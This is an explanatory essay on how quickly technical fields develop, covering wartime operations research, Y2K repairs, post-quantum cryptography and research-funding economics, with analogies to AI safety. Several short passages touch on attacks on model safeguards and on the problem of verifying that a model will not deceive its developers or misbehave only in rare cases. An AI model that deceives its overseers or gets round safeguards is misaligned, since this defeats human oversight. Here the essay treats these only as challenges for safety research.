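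The term "operational research" first appeared during the air exercises of 1938, and A. P. Rowe, Bawdsey's superintendent, seems to have coined it. A year later Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, found Williams's group so useful that he asked for a permanent section at his headquarters.

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, had sat on the committee that oversaw the development of radar. In August 1940, the army's Anti-Aircraft Command asked him to gather scientists to help its gunners aim, according to *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, a biography from INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research. The group, nicknamed "Blackett's Circus", included physiologists, an astronomer and a mathematician. The gunners fired about 20,000 rounds for each aircraft they shot down at the start of the German bombing campaign, and about 4,000 by the following summer.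 Blackett, quoted in the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*, attributed the improvement to better instruments as well as better methods.

In March 1941 he moved to Coastal Command, which protected shipping from the air, and that December he moved to the Admiralty. By then he had built two groups in 16 months and was about to build a third. In the autumn of 1941 he also wrote a memorandum, "Scientists at the Operational Level", which helped define the subject.

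The US Navy asked for civilian scientists in March 1942. Philip Morse, an acoustics researcher from MIT, started in May with a team of seven, which grew to 73 by the end of the war and included geologists, actuaries and a champion chess player. The group, later called the Operations Research Group, first worked on U-boats, but its final report, ORG (1945), describes separate teams for submarines, air operations, anti-aircraft defense and amphibious landings. Blackett's memorandum inspired the navy's group, Bomber Command's section trained the first section in the US Eighth Air Force, and Fighter Command's section supplied the heads of most later sections in the Royal Air Force.

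### Where to set the depth charges

The field's most famous study concerned depth charges, bombs that explode underwater at a preset depth. In the first two years of the war, aircrews usually set them for 100 to 150 feet. A Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War* traces this setting to an estimate of how far a U-boat could dive after its lookouts saw the aircraft.

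E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section (not the Williams of Bawdsey), analyzed the attacks up to August 1941. About 1% had definitely sunk the U-boat, another 2.5% had probably sunk it, and 15% had done some damage. In about 40% of attacks, the U-boat was still visible when the charges fell or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. A 250-pound charge could destroy a U-boat only if it exploded within 15 to 20 feet of the hull. A charge that exploded 100 feet down could sink a U-boat at depths between about 80 and 120 feet, but would do little to one at the surface. A charge set to explode at 25 feet could sink one in roughly the top 45 feet.

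The old, deep setting suited the other 60% of U-boats, which had had time to dive, but the crews no longer knew where those U-boats were, since a submerged submarine can turn in any direction. Williams estimated that a U-boat at or near the surface was potentially about ten times as important a target. If this means that a charge at the right depth was ten times as likely to sink it, and the chance of sinking a long-submerged U-boat was *p*, then in 100 attacks deep charges would sink 60 × *p* U-boats and shallow ones 40 × 10*p*, or 400*p*, nearly seven times as many.

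The Naval Submarine League says the sinking rate improved immediately after the change, but other sources describe a slower process. A paper of December 1939 had already made Williams's main point. The Air Ministry says that in 1941 the charges could not explode shallower than 100 feet, and that a fuse for 25 feet arrived only in July 1942. According to Lancaster University, the charges were set to 50 feet by the end of 1941, which the section still considered too deep. Timothy Walton, an independent scholar, also describes a gradual change after a long effort to convince the air staff. So this famously quick success took about a year from analysis to full use, and two and a half years from the first paper.

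According to one commonly quoted comparison, the share of attacks that sank a U-boat rose from 1% to 7% after the change, close to what the rough calculation predicts. But the two percentages may not be comparable, because the 1% matches the official figure for all attacks, while the 7% supposedly covers only attacks on submerged U-boats. The official history gives a much larger rise for attacks on visible U-boats, from 2 or 3% in 1941 to about 40% in 1944. Walton gives 60% for the last months of the war, when there were few such attacks.

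The depth setting can't explain all of that. Charges with a more powerful explosive arrived in April 1942 and a better bombsight in mid-1943. The section also began measuring photographs of attacks. Crews thought they missed by about 20 yards along their line of flight, but the photographs showed 50 to 60. Their instructions were to aim ahead of a moving U-boat, and they were aiming too far ahead. Walton reports 50% more kills after Coastal Command dropped that rule. In March 1943 the section recommended dropping the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, and calculated that this would raise the kill rate from 19% to 26%.

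Most of these figures come from the scientists themselves. The Air Ministry's historians relied mainly on accounts that the sections wrote after the war. Walton draws heavily on *O.R. in World War 2* (1973), which the biologist Conrad Waddington, a former head of the Coastal Command section, wrote as an official report in 1946. Such accounts are unlikely to give the section too little credit. Walton, for instance, credits it with getting the aircraft painted white to make them harder to see, whereas the Air Ministry says that some squadrons had already asked to paint theirs light blue and that the section encouraged them. The section also made mistakes, such as being pessimistic about the bombsight that eventually worked.

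### Why it went quickly

Much of the wartime work needed only careful counting and basic statistics, according to INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*. Even the section's theory of searching for U-boats started from a simple formula:

sightings = U-boats on the surface per square mile × hours flown × speed × width searched

The section knew the sightings, hours and speed, and the Admiralty could estimate how many U-boats were crossing the Bay of Biscay on their way to the Atlantic. From these figures the section could calculate the width of the strip of sea that an aircraft effectively searched. As a made-up example, suppose aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour over an area with one surfaced U-boat per 10,000 square miles, and make 60 sightings. They have effectively searched a strip 5 miles wide. If the same effort produces 24 sightings the next month, the strip has shrunk to 2 miles,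 and the U-boats have probably found a way to detect aircraft sooner.

The scientists also had data that nobody had properly studied. An infantryman who survived his first battles learned from them, but an anti-submarine crew might see one U-boat in the whole war. HistoryNet quotes Morse: "There was no such thing as an experienced antisubmarine air crew". Only someone who read every crew's reports could find out what worked. By the Naval Submarine League's account, Morse's group usually saw its advice in use one or two months after starting a project. Its first studies of a problem often brought the largest gains.

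Quick feedback also showed when a method had stopped working. From May to early August 1943, aircraft sank 28 U-boats in the Bay of Biscay campaign. Then the Germans went back to crossing the bay submerged by day, and 32 U-boats crossed in August without a loss.

Commanders could act on the advice at once, and some insisted on having it. Dowding's successor demanded that the Fighter Command section answer to him rather than to the Air Ministry. Germany had excellent scientists but nothing equivalent, and Walton notes that Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, did not ask scientists how to improve them until the summer of 1943, when he was already losing. But working closely with a commander could also make advisers less candid. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who worked in Bomber Command's section, titled one account of his time there "A Failure of Intelligence", and recalled a chief who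 preferred to tell the commander what he wanted to hear.

The recruits were already researchers, and some were outstanding. Lancaster University counts two Nobel Prize winners in the Coastal Command section, which averaged 16 members. But the Fighter Command section, which had 63 scientists in 1943, employed botanists, schoolmasters, graduates in English and an insurance executive. Such people could become useful quickly because the mathematics was simple and colleagues who knew the problem worked in the same building.

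One case can't show which of these conditions were essential. They probably reinforced one another, since simple mathematics would have achieved little without the attack reports, and neither would have achieved much without a commander who read the analysis.

### Three dates for one field

| Standard | Evidence | Date | Years after 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable result | Methods of guiding fighters by radar, which Fighter Command used in the Battle of Britain | 1938–1940 | 1–3 |
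| Self-sustaining | A British club (1948) and journal (1950); American societies (1952 and 1953) | 1948–1953 | 11–16 |
| Mature | Standard textbooks, an agreed mathematical core and university chairs | Late 1950s to mid-1960s | About 20–27 |

Counting from Biggin Hill in 1936 would add a year to each interval. The middle row involves the most judgment, because the field could be called established by 1942, after five years, when all three British armed services and the US Navy had operations research groups. But governments at war were funding those groups, and nobody knew whether the money would continue after the war. Stronger evidence came later, when companies and universities took up the subject without Blackett, its most famous founder, who wrote the first article in the field's first journal but otherwise went back to physics.

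Publication was also slow. Morse and Kimball's *Methods of operations research* (1951) was classified when it first appeared just after the war, so most students had to wait several years to read it. The University of Lancaster founded its chair in 1964.

Operations research is the standard example of a field that arose almost overnight, yet it took 11 to 16 years to become self-sustaining, a little less than Snodin and Kinniment's median of 18. A pessimist can cite this history as support for the premise that engineered fields take ten to thirty years to mature. But the results that mattered most in the war came long before the field was self-sustaining, from people who had no textbook or degree in the subject.

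### Old methods in a new place

Operations research may not have been a new field in the Second World War. In the First World War, A. V. Hill studied anti-aircraft gunnery for the British Army, and he later sat with Blackett on the radar committee. Thomas Edison collected statistics on U-boats for the US Navy to find safer routes for merchant ships. His work seems to have had little lasting effect, since the navy had to rediscover his methods in the next war.

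Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of radar, nevertheless said he knew of no earlier work that counted as operational research. By his definition, scientists had to study actual operations at the request of the people responsible for them, in order to improve similar ones. This mostly describes a working relationship rather than a theory. On this view, the war years changed where scientists worked and who listened to them, and Edison had been held back more by a lack of listeners than by a lack of methods. INFORMS dates the focus on sophisticated mathematics to the postwar civilian profession. The simplex algorithm, for example, which finds the best way to divide limited resources among competing uses, dates from 1947. The field's rapid early progress therefore came largely from applying old methods, and developing new ones took longer.

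This makes operations research a better guide to some kinds of AI safety work than to others. A company that records attempts to misuse its models could check whether its safeguards target the attacks that happen, and measure the effect of a change within weeks. Attackers would adapt, as U-boat crews did, so the company would have to keep checking. The statistics are not difficult, and many people in neighboring fields already know them.

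Nobody has a file of past attempts to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI that researchers could study. Coastal Command learned from roughly a hundred attacks for every one that definitely sank a U-boat, and it could tolerate the failures. Its scientists also saw the reports of every attack, whereas AI companies keep most of the comparable records private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's best evidence.

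The number of scientists is a smaller obstacle than access. The 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety could staff more than 60 groups the size of the 16-person Coastal Command section, but AI companies would have to let them in.

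## Technical work done to a fixed date: Y2K and post-quantum cryptography

The wartime scientists worked fast without knowing when the war would end. The people who repaired the world's computers before 1 January 2000 had known their exact deadline for decades. Cryptographers are now replacing the codes that protect the internet because they expect a quantum computer to break them eventually. Nobody knows when that will happen, so governments have had to choose deadlines for the replacement.

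### Two missing digits

Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing 1965 as 65. They expected new equipment to replace the old long before the century ended, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Instead, companies kept adding to old software, and by the 1990s much of it would read 2000 as 1900. For example, a bank card issued in 1997 and valid until 2000 should last three years, but a computer that stores two-digit years calculates 00 − 97 = −97 and rejects the card.

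Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about the Y2K problem in print in the 1970s, with little effect. Failures persuaded more people. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recounts that in 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88". By 1996 the New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year, $30 million project, but most organizations had barely begun. In a British survey of 535 organizations in May 1995, 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were, and 8% of the organizations had carried out a full audit.

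Most Y2K spending therefore came late. The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) puts federal spending at $65 million in fiscal 1996, $815 million in 1997, $2.6 billion in 1998 and $4.1 billion in 1999. About 80% of the $8.4 billion total was spent in 1998 and 1999. In a Commerce Department study, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Brown and Campbell (1999) estimated that the whole country's spending came to about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per resident, and peaked at about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives the total as $114 billion.

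### A labor problem

Programmers already knew how to fix Y2K. They could rewrite every date with four digits, the most thorough and most expensive method because every connected system had to change at once. They could also replace the whole system, or use "windowing", which kept two digits and added a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheap, but it only postponed the problem to the end of the window. In January 1997 the British standards body published four short rules for software, including one that 2000 is a leap year. Y2K was a nearly ideal case under Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions for quick technological fixes.

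Most of the cost lay in finding the dates and testing the repairs. The Union Pacific railroad had 7,000 programs with 12 million lines of code, and estimated that converting them would take 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year. That is about one line a minute, even though most lines had nothing to do with dates. Brown and Campbell report that testing could take up to half the total cost, and some experts found faults in 5 to 10% of software even after programmers had repaired and extensively checked it. Many companies had also lost track of what software they owned. When Thomas, who led this work internationally for the consultants Deloitte & Touche, addressed 60 computing directors from one corporate group, none was confident they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing errors.

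Equipment with built-in chips was harder to deal with, because engineers had to check thousands of devices to find a few faulty ones. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and about three of those would have gone wrong.

Money could buy the labor needed for Y2K repairs. Retired programmers came back at high salaries, and software companies wrote tools that searched code automatically. In 1996 people expected the cost of repairing a line of code to rise from a dollar or two to more than $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. According to Thomas, it fell to a few cents. The GAO, Congress's auditor, published guides to assessment in 1997 and contingency planning in 1998, so agencies did not have to invent their own procedures. In May 1997 only 21% of the federal government's critical systems were ready. By December 1999, 6,167 out of 6,175 were.

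Outside pressure also helped, by giving boards that had left the matter to their technicians a reason to read about it. By 1997 most British audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems would work. Visa threatened monthly fines for banks whose equipment rejected cards expiring in "00".

### Did the work prevent a disaster?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, jammed ticket machines on Australian buses and a $91,250 bill for a video rental, and people fixed most such faults within hours. The most harmful failure in his account was discovered only later. A computer used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

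In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist, argues that most Y2K spending was wasted, as he had also said before the date. He notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Italians worked only on critical systems. Italy was fine, as were small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing. He thinks most organizations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, except where a system had to run without interruption. He says they could have seen this in 1999, when many organizations started their 2000 financial year. A consulting firm had predicted that 35% of failures would happen that year, but no critical system failed.

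The last argument is weaker than it looks. Brown and Campbell explain that the early errors tended to affect forecasts and schedules rather than basic operations, so a quiet 1999 was only modest evidence of how control systems would behave in 2000. The Italian comparison is better evidence, but Italy did do some work on the problem. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body created under the United Nations, for 1999 spending per telephone line, a rough way to adjust for how much technology a country had. The US spent about $195, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* adds that big companies in Italy and Spain treated Y2K as a global problem whatever their governments did.

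At Italy's rate, the US would have spent about $17 billion in 1999 instead of $34 billion. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that Americans wasted about half of that year's spending, not most of it. Not everyone could have copied Italy, because late starters used tools that early starters had paid for and bought equipment that suppliers had already corrected for American and British customers. According to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), many late starters also set their computers' clocks back, which put off the repair.

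Several officials defended the spending. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, argued that private boards would never have allowed hundreds of millions of dollars in needless repairs, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). But Quiggin argues persuasively that a manager who proposed waiting would get little credit if he was right and all the blame if he was wrong, while a manager who repaired everything could call a quiet New Year a success. Still, testers found real faults, some serious. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.

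Repairing critical systems was probably worth the money, but much of the other work probably wasn't, especially the hunt for faulty chips. Forecasters had expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail. The Senate committee reports that tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%, so the forecast was at least 2,000 times too high. According to Barton in the New Zealand Herald, the research firm IDC put the worldwide waste at $70 billion, about a fifth of the $320 billion it estimated was spent in total. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission called the reasoning flawed because it relied on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. Quiggin found no serious government evaluation of the costs and benefits, so the dispute still rests on comparisons between countries that differ in many ways.

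### From McEliece to a standard

When a browser connects to a bank, the two have to agree on a secret key over a line that other people may be watching. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. Shor's algorithm of 1994 would let a large quantum computer solve those problems quickly. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that, as far as anyone knows, a quantum computer can't solve quickly either.

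One such method had existed since 1978, when Robert McEliece, an American engineer, proposed encrypting messages with error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled transmission. The sender garbles the message on purpose, and only the owner of the private key knows the structure needed to undo the damage. McEliece wasn't thinking of quantum computers, but Shor's algorithm doesn't help against his system. Hardly anyone used it because its keys are so large. Modern versions need a public key of at least 260,000 bytes, about a thousand times the size of the usual key for RSA, the most famous of the older methods.

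The method that eventually won began in 2005, when the computer scientist Oded Regev showed that a problem called "learning with errors" could support encryption. School algebra can recover the unknown numbers in a set of linear equations if you know enough exact answers, but adding a small random error to each answer makes the problem extremely hard. Keys based on a variant of this problem are about 1,200 bytes long, which most systems can handle.

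According to *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015), viable replacements existed, but the work ahead would be neither easy nor fast. In December 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, asked the world's cryptographers to submit candidates. It had chosen a cipher the same way between 1997 and 2001.

| Date | What NIST did | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Accepted complete submissions | 69 |
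| January 2019 | Chose the second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Chose the third round | 7 finalists, 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | Picked winners and kept others for more study | 4 winners, 4 under study |
| August 2024 | Published its first standards | 3 standards |
| March 2025 | Picked a backup for key exchange | 1 |

Each team had to publish a full specification, working code and a claim about how much computation an attacker would need. Anyone could then look for an attack that needed less, and rival teams had good reason to. Attacks broke some candidates within weeks. According to the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, by 2023 known attacks put nearly half of the original 69 below the minimum security NIST had asked for.

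Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a digital signature method from 2005, was one of the seven finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed that he could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE was among the four methods that NIST kept for study on 5 July 2022. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. They used a 1997 theorem in pure mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to the 2011 idea behind SIKE. Neither attack needed a quantum computer.

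These failures suggest why money could not have shortened the competition much. The main evidence that a code is safe is that able people have tried for years to break it and failed. If a deadline had forced NIST to standardize its finalists in 2020, a laptop could have broken one of the three signature methods. Researchers nearly missed the flaw in SIKE even after four and a half years of public attempts to break it.

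Engineers protected themselves by combining the new methods with conventional ones. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, an attacker would have had to break both SIKE and a conventional method. Many current systems also combine the two.

### Deployment

Replacing cryptography takes much longer than fixing a software bug. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* explains that a company can patch faulty software once someone finds the fault, but cryptography is built into other systems, and there is no quick fix when it breaks without a replacement ready.

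Governments have therefore set dates. As of late 2026, the best-known schedules are these:

- The US National Security Agency wants new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from January 2027, and aims to finish the transition by 2035.
- NIST proposed in 2024 to discourage the most common older key sizes after 2030 and forbid all the vulnerable methods after 2035.
- The British cyber security agency asks organizations to know what they have to replace by 2028, finish the most important work by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035.
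- EU countries have agreed to start by the end of 2026 and to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030.

Google, which builds quantum computers itself, said in March 2026 that it aims to finish by 2029.

Web browsing moved much faster than these schedules require. Google turned on post-quantum key exchange by default in its Chrome browser in 2024. By October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that post-quantum key exchange protected most of the connections people made through its network. A few companies control the browsers and many of the servers and can update both remotely, while bank machines, satellites and factory equipment have many owners and may stay in use for twenty years.

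| Stage | Y2K | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Build the science | None needed | 1994 to 2016, 22 years, with a useful start in 1978 |
| Choose a standard | Rules published in January 1997 | December 2016 to August 2024, nearly 8 years |
| Deploy it | About 1995 to 1999, 5 years | 2024 to 2035 as planned, 11 years |

The total for post-quantum cryptography is 41 years, which a pessimist about AI safety could cite. An optimist could point out that the new key exchange reached most people's browsers in two years.

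### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organization should worry. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives it as

X + Y > Z

where *X* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* is the number of years it takes to change to new cryptography, and *Z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. If the inequality holds, there is trouble. The reason *X* matters is that a spy can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them when the machine arrives.

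Suppose a tax office must keep records secret for 7 years and needs 8 years to change its systems, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption will arrive in 12. Because 7 + 8 = 15 is more than 12, some records could be exposed too soon. A record encrypted the old way in year 8 should stay secret until year 15, but a spy could read it in year 12. The same risk applies to everything encrypted the old way after year 5. To be safe, the office needed to start three years ago. A hospital that must protect records for 50 years would be at risk even if it could change its systems overnight, because messages a spy copies today would become readable 38 years too soon. A digital signature that only has to stop forgeries at the moment of use needs no protection afterwards (*X* = 0), so an 8-year change would finish in time.

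*Z* is the hardest term to estimate. In April 2015 Mosca gave one chance in seven that a quantum computer would break some important public-key method by 2026, and one in two by 2031. No one has publicly reported such a break, but the University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that an adversary who succeeded might not announce it. If none has occurred, Mosca's odds imply about a 42% chance of one between now and 2031 ((1/2 − 1/7) ÷ 6/7). Better algorithms can also shorten *Z* without a bigger machine. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a common RSA key would take 20 million error-prone quantum bits, and in 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million. Existing machines are still far smaller, but on Mosca's original odds a migration that ends in 2035 has an even chance of finishing too late.

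### The same sum for AI safety

Some of Mosca's terms carry over to AI safety. *Z* becomes the time until advanced AI, for which forecasts range from 2027 to past 2050. *Y* becomes the time AI companies need to adopt a safety method. That may take weeks, or years if a government has to pass a law and hire inspectors first.

The closest counterpart to *X* is how long an old model stays in circulation. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it, so *X* is close to zero. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy indefinitely. People may later find ways to make that model more dangerous, and the developer can't recall it, just as nobody can recall a message a spy has already copied.

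But Mosca's inequality starts from the point at which a replacement exists. AI safety needs two more terms, *S* for the years of science and *C* for the years of checking, which makes the condition for trouble

S + C + X + Y > Z

For a safeguard against misuse, one can guess at these times. A method that already exists, needs a year of public attack and takes three months to adopt will be ready in time if advanced AI is more than 15 months away. For controlling systems much more capable than people, *S* has no defensible value, because nobody in AI safety yet knows what a solution would look like. Programmers knew how to fix Y2K before it became a problem. Post-quantum cryptography took 22 years to get from Shor's algorithm to the call for proposals, but by then its researchers had long known what a solution would look like.

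*C* poses a different kind of difficulty. NIST's competition worked because each candidate came with a claim that an attacker could refute. AI companies could do something similar for misuse. For example, a company could claim that getting its model to help design a given class of weapon takes at least 200 hours of effort, publish the safeguard, and pay anyone who disproves the claim. It is much less clear how to refute the claim that a model will not deceive its developers. Attackers would need to know what deception looks like inside the model, and they might never trigger bad behavior that occurs only in rare circumstances.

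Evidence also lasts longer in cryptography, because a code stays the same and each year it survives adds to the case for it. AI models keep changing, so part of the evidence stops applying with each release. Nobody can attack the safeguards of a model that doesn't exist yet, so much of *C* can't begin until *Z* has almost run out. A developer could make time for this testing by holding back a finished model while outsiders attack it. Six months would be a long delay for an AI company, but cryptographers took 11 years to find the flaw in SIKE.

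## Statistical studies of money and recruited scientists

Y2K managers could pay for a skill that programmers already had, but research funders usually want scientists to do something they haven't done before. The pessimist doubts that money or recruits can speed this up by much. Wartime histories can't settle whether they can, so economists have compared more similar groups, such as scientists who won a grant and equally good ones who did not, or areas of chemistry that gained refugees and areas that did not.

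### Paying scientists to change topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, mostly pays for projects that scientists propose themselves. It also holds grant competitions on topics it chooses, typically setting aside $2–3 million for something as narrow as brain tumors in children. The economist Kyle Myers used these competitions to estimate how much it costs to get a scientist to change topics.

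Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both differences faded after four to five years, about as long as many NIH grants last. The grants paid for work on the topic but did not turn many of the winners into permanent members of the field.

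He then looked at who chose to apply, using an algorithm to score how similar each scientist's past papers were to each request from NIH. Scientists whose earlier work fits a request give up little by applying, while those whose work is less similar need more money to do so. The pattern of applications therefore shows how much extra money it takes to make up for a given lack of similarity. Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applications that being at the 80th percentile did.

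Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the main estimate from an early version of the paper. Getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a usual grant of about $330,000 a year, close to the average new NIH award of about $360,000 in 2006 reported in Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences* (2009).

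One standard deviation is a modest move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be close to her last project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be a typical next project, one standard deviation further away, and she would want four times the funding to choose it over the dengue project. In his 2019 account, Myers estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work would cost roughly $4 million, much more than any common NIH grant.

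These are *expected* sums, which take account of the chance of winning. If a scientist has one chance in four of winning a grant, guaranteeing her the same grant also quadruples her expected funding. So if scientists respond to expected money, as the estimate assumes, a funder might persuade someone to move by guaranteeing one grant of ordinary size. But without a competition, the funder would have less evidence about whose proposal is best.

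Changing topics is expensive partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and partly because a specialist's knowledge is worth less on another topic. A machine learning researcher who takes up AI safety can usually keep the same computers and software, so switching should cost less, though nobody has measured it. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these competitions to fill gaps in what scientists propose unprompted. If scientists avoid those topics for good reasons, his estimate of the general cost of changing direction would be too high. But Congress and patient groups push for some of the topics, and these may be scientifically promising, which would make his estimate too low.

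*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that more productive scientists pursued targeted grants. Their productivity may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

### When money grows faster than the supply of scientists

Most research money goes to salaries. If the number of scientists can't rise quickly, employers with more to spend bid against one another for the same people, and part of the new budget raises their pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee (1998) tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, using survey data on American earnings. He found that federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in occupations tied to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what government research funding achieves might be 30 to 50% too high. His evidence comes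 largely from a few national booms and busts in spending, so other changes in the same years could explain some of the rise in pay.

Suppose a funder raises its budget by 50%, salaries are two-thirds of its costs, and pay rises by 15%. Each project then costs 10% more, so the funder gets 36% more research instead of 50%.

Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000) that the US government had focused too much on increasing demand for scientists and too little on whether universities would train more of them. Higher pay should eventually attract more people, but they have to train first. Romer argues mostly from theory and does not estimate the length of the delay.

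Between 1998 and 2003, the annual budget of NIH rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen put the increase at 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Adjusting for consumer prices instead gives 76%. Between 1997 and 2003, the average new grant grew by 59% before inflation, but the number of new grants grew by only 30%. Some of the larger grants must have paid for more work per project, and some for the same work at higher prices.

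Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that American science produced more because the NIH budget doubled. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories grew steadily after 1999, and biology and medicine did not take a larger share of American papers, even though they received a larger share of basic research funding. The comparison is weak because, as Freeman and Van Reenen concede, nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and a count of papers ignores their quality. Their publication data also stop around 2005, when many projects that began in 2003 would still have been running.

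Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who just won an NIH grant with scientists who just missed one, from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A likely reason for the small effect is that many of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The result applies to borderline applicants in a field with many funders. In a field with few funders, such as AI safety, a rejected applicant may have no other source of money, so a grant could make more difference.

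Freeman and Van Reenen think the doubling went badly partly because it was so fast. They describe research as a stock of working scientists:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

Here *K*ₜ is the number of scientists in year *t*, *I*ₜ is the number of recruits and *δ* is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field of 100 scientists loses 5% of them a year and must grow by a net ten a year to reach 150 in five years. It needs 15 recruits in the first year and 17 in the fifth. Staying at 150 then takes only 7.5 recruits a year, so more than half of the next group of trainees will find no opening, even without a budget cut.

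Fast growth is also disruptive, since laboratories have to find space, buy equipment and train several newcomers at once. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these costs rise more than proportionately with the number of scientists added each year. If they rise with the square of that number, adding 50 scientists over five years costs twice as much as adding them over ten (5 × 10² = 500, against 10 × 5² = 250).

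After doubling, NIH's budget had fallen by about 11% in real terms by 2007. The success rate for new proposals dropped from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006, and scientists responded by writing more of them. Among winners of new grants, the share who succeeded on their first attempt fell from 51% in 2003 to 28% in 2007. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the doubling made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

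The number of postdocs (researchers with a doctorate but not yet a permanent post) rose rapidly during the doubling. Much of the rise came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the US. Higher spending can therefore increase the number of scientists within a few years if laboratories can recruit from abroad. But most of the newcomers joined existing laboratories, and the number of people leading laboratories barely changed.

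Short gaps in funding also do damage. According to *Science, Interrupted*, laboratories whose NIH grant renewals were delayed cut their spending by an average of over 20% a month during the two years around the delay, and by over 90% at the worst point. They mostly cut spending on employees, and laboratories with other grants cut less. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant for a university fund that would support laboratories during such gaps.

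Their main advice, to grow gradually, assumes that the same research is worth about as much in ten years as in five. A funder with a deadline might reasonably pay for speed, as the wartime office did, but she should expect to pay more for each useful result, and to owe something to the people she recruited if the money runs out.

### The cost to the person who moves

A scientist who accepts the money may also do worse work. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far about 26 million papers were from their authors' earlier work. They compared the journals that each paper cited with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years:

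pivot = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are lists of how often the new paper and the old ones cite each journal. A pivot of 0 means that the author cites the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means that the lists have nothing in common. Suppose a researcher used to cite one physics journal 80% of the time and one computing journal 20% of the time, and the new paper reverses the proportions. The pivot is 1 − 0.32/0.68, or about 0.53.

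Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were high-impact, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. They found this penalty for moving away from earlier work in nearly every field and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

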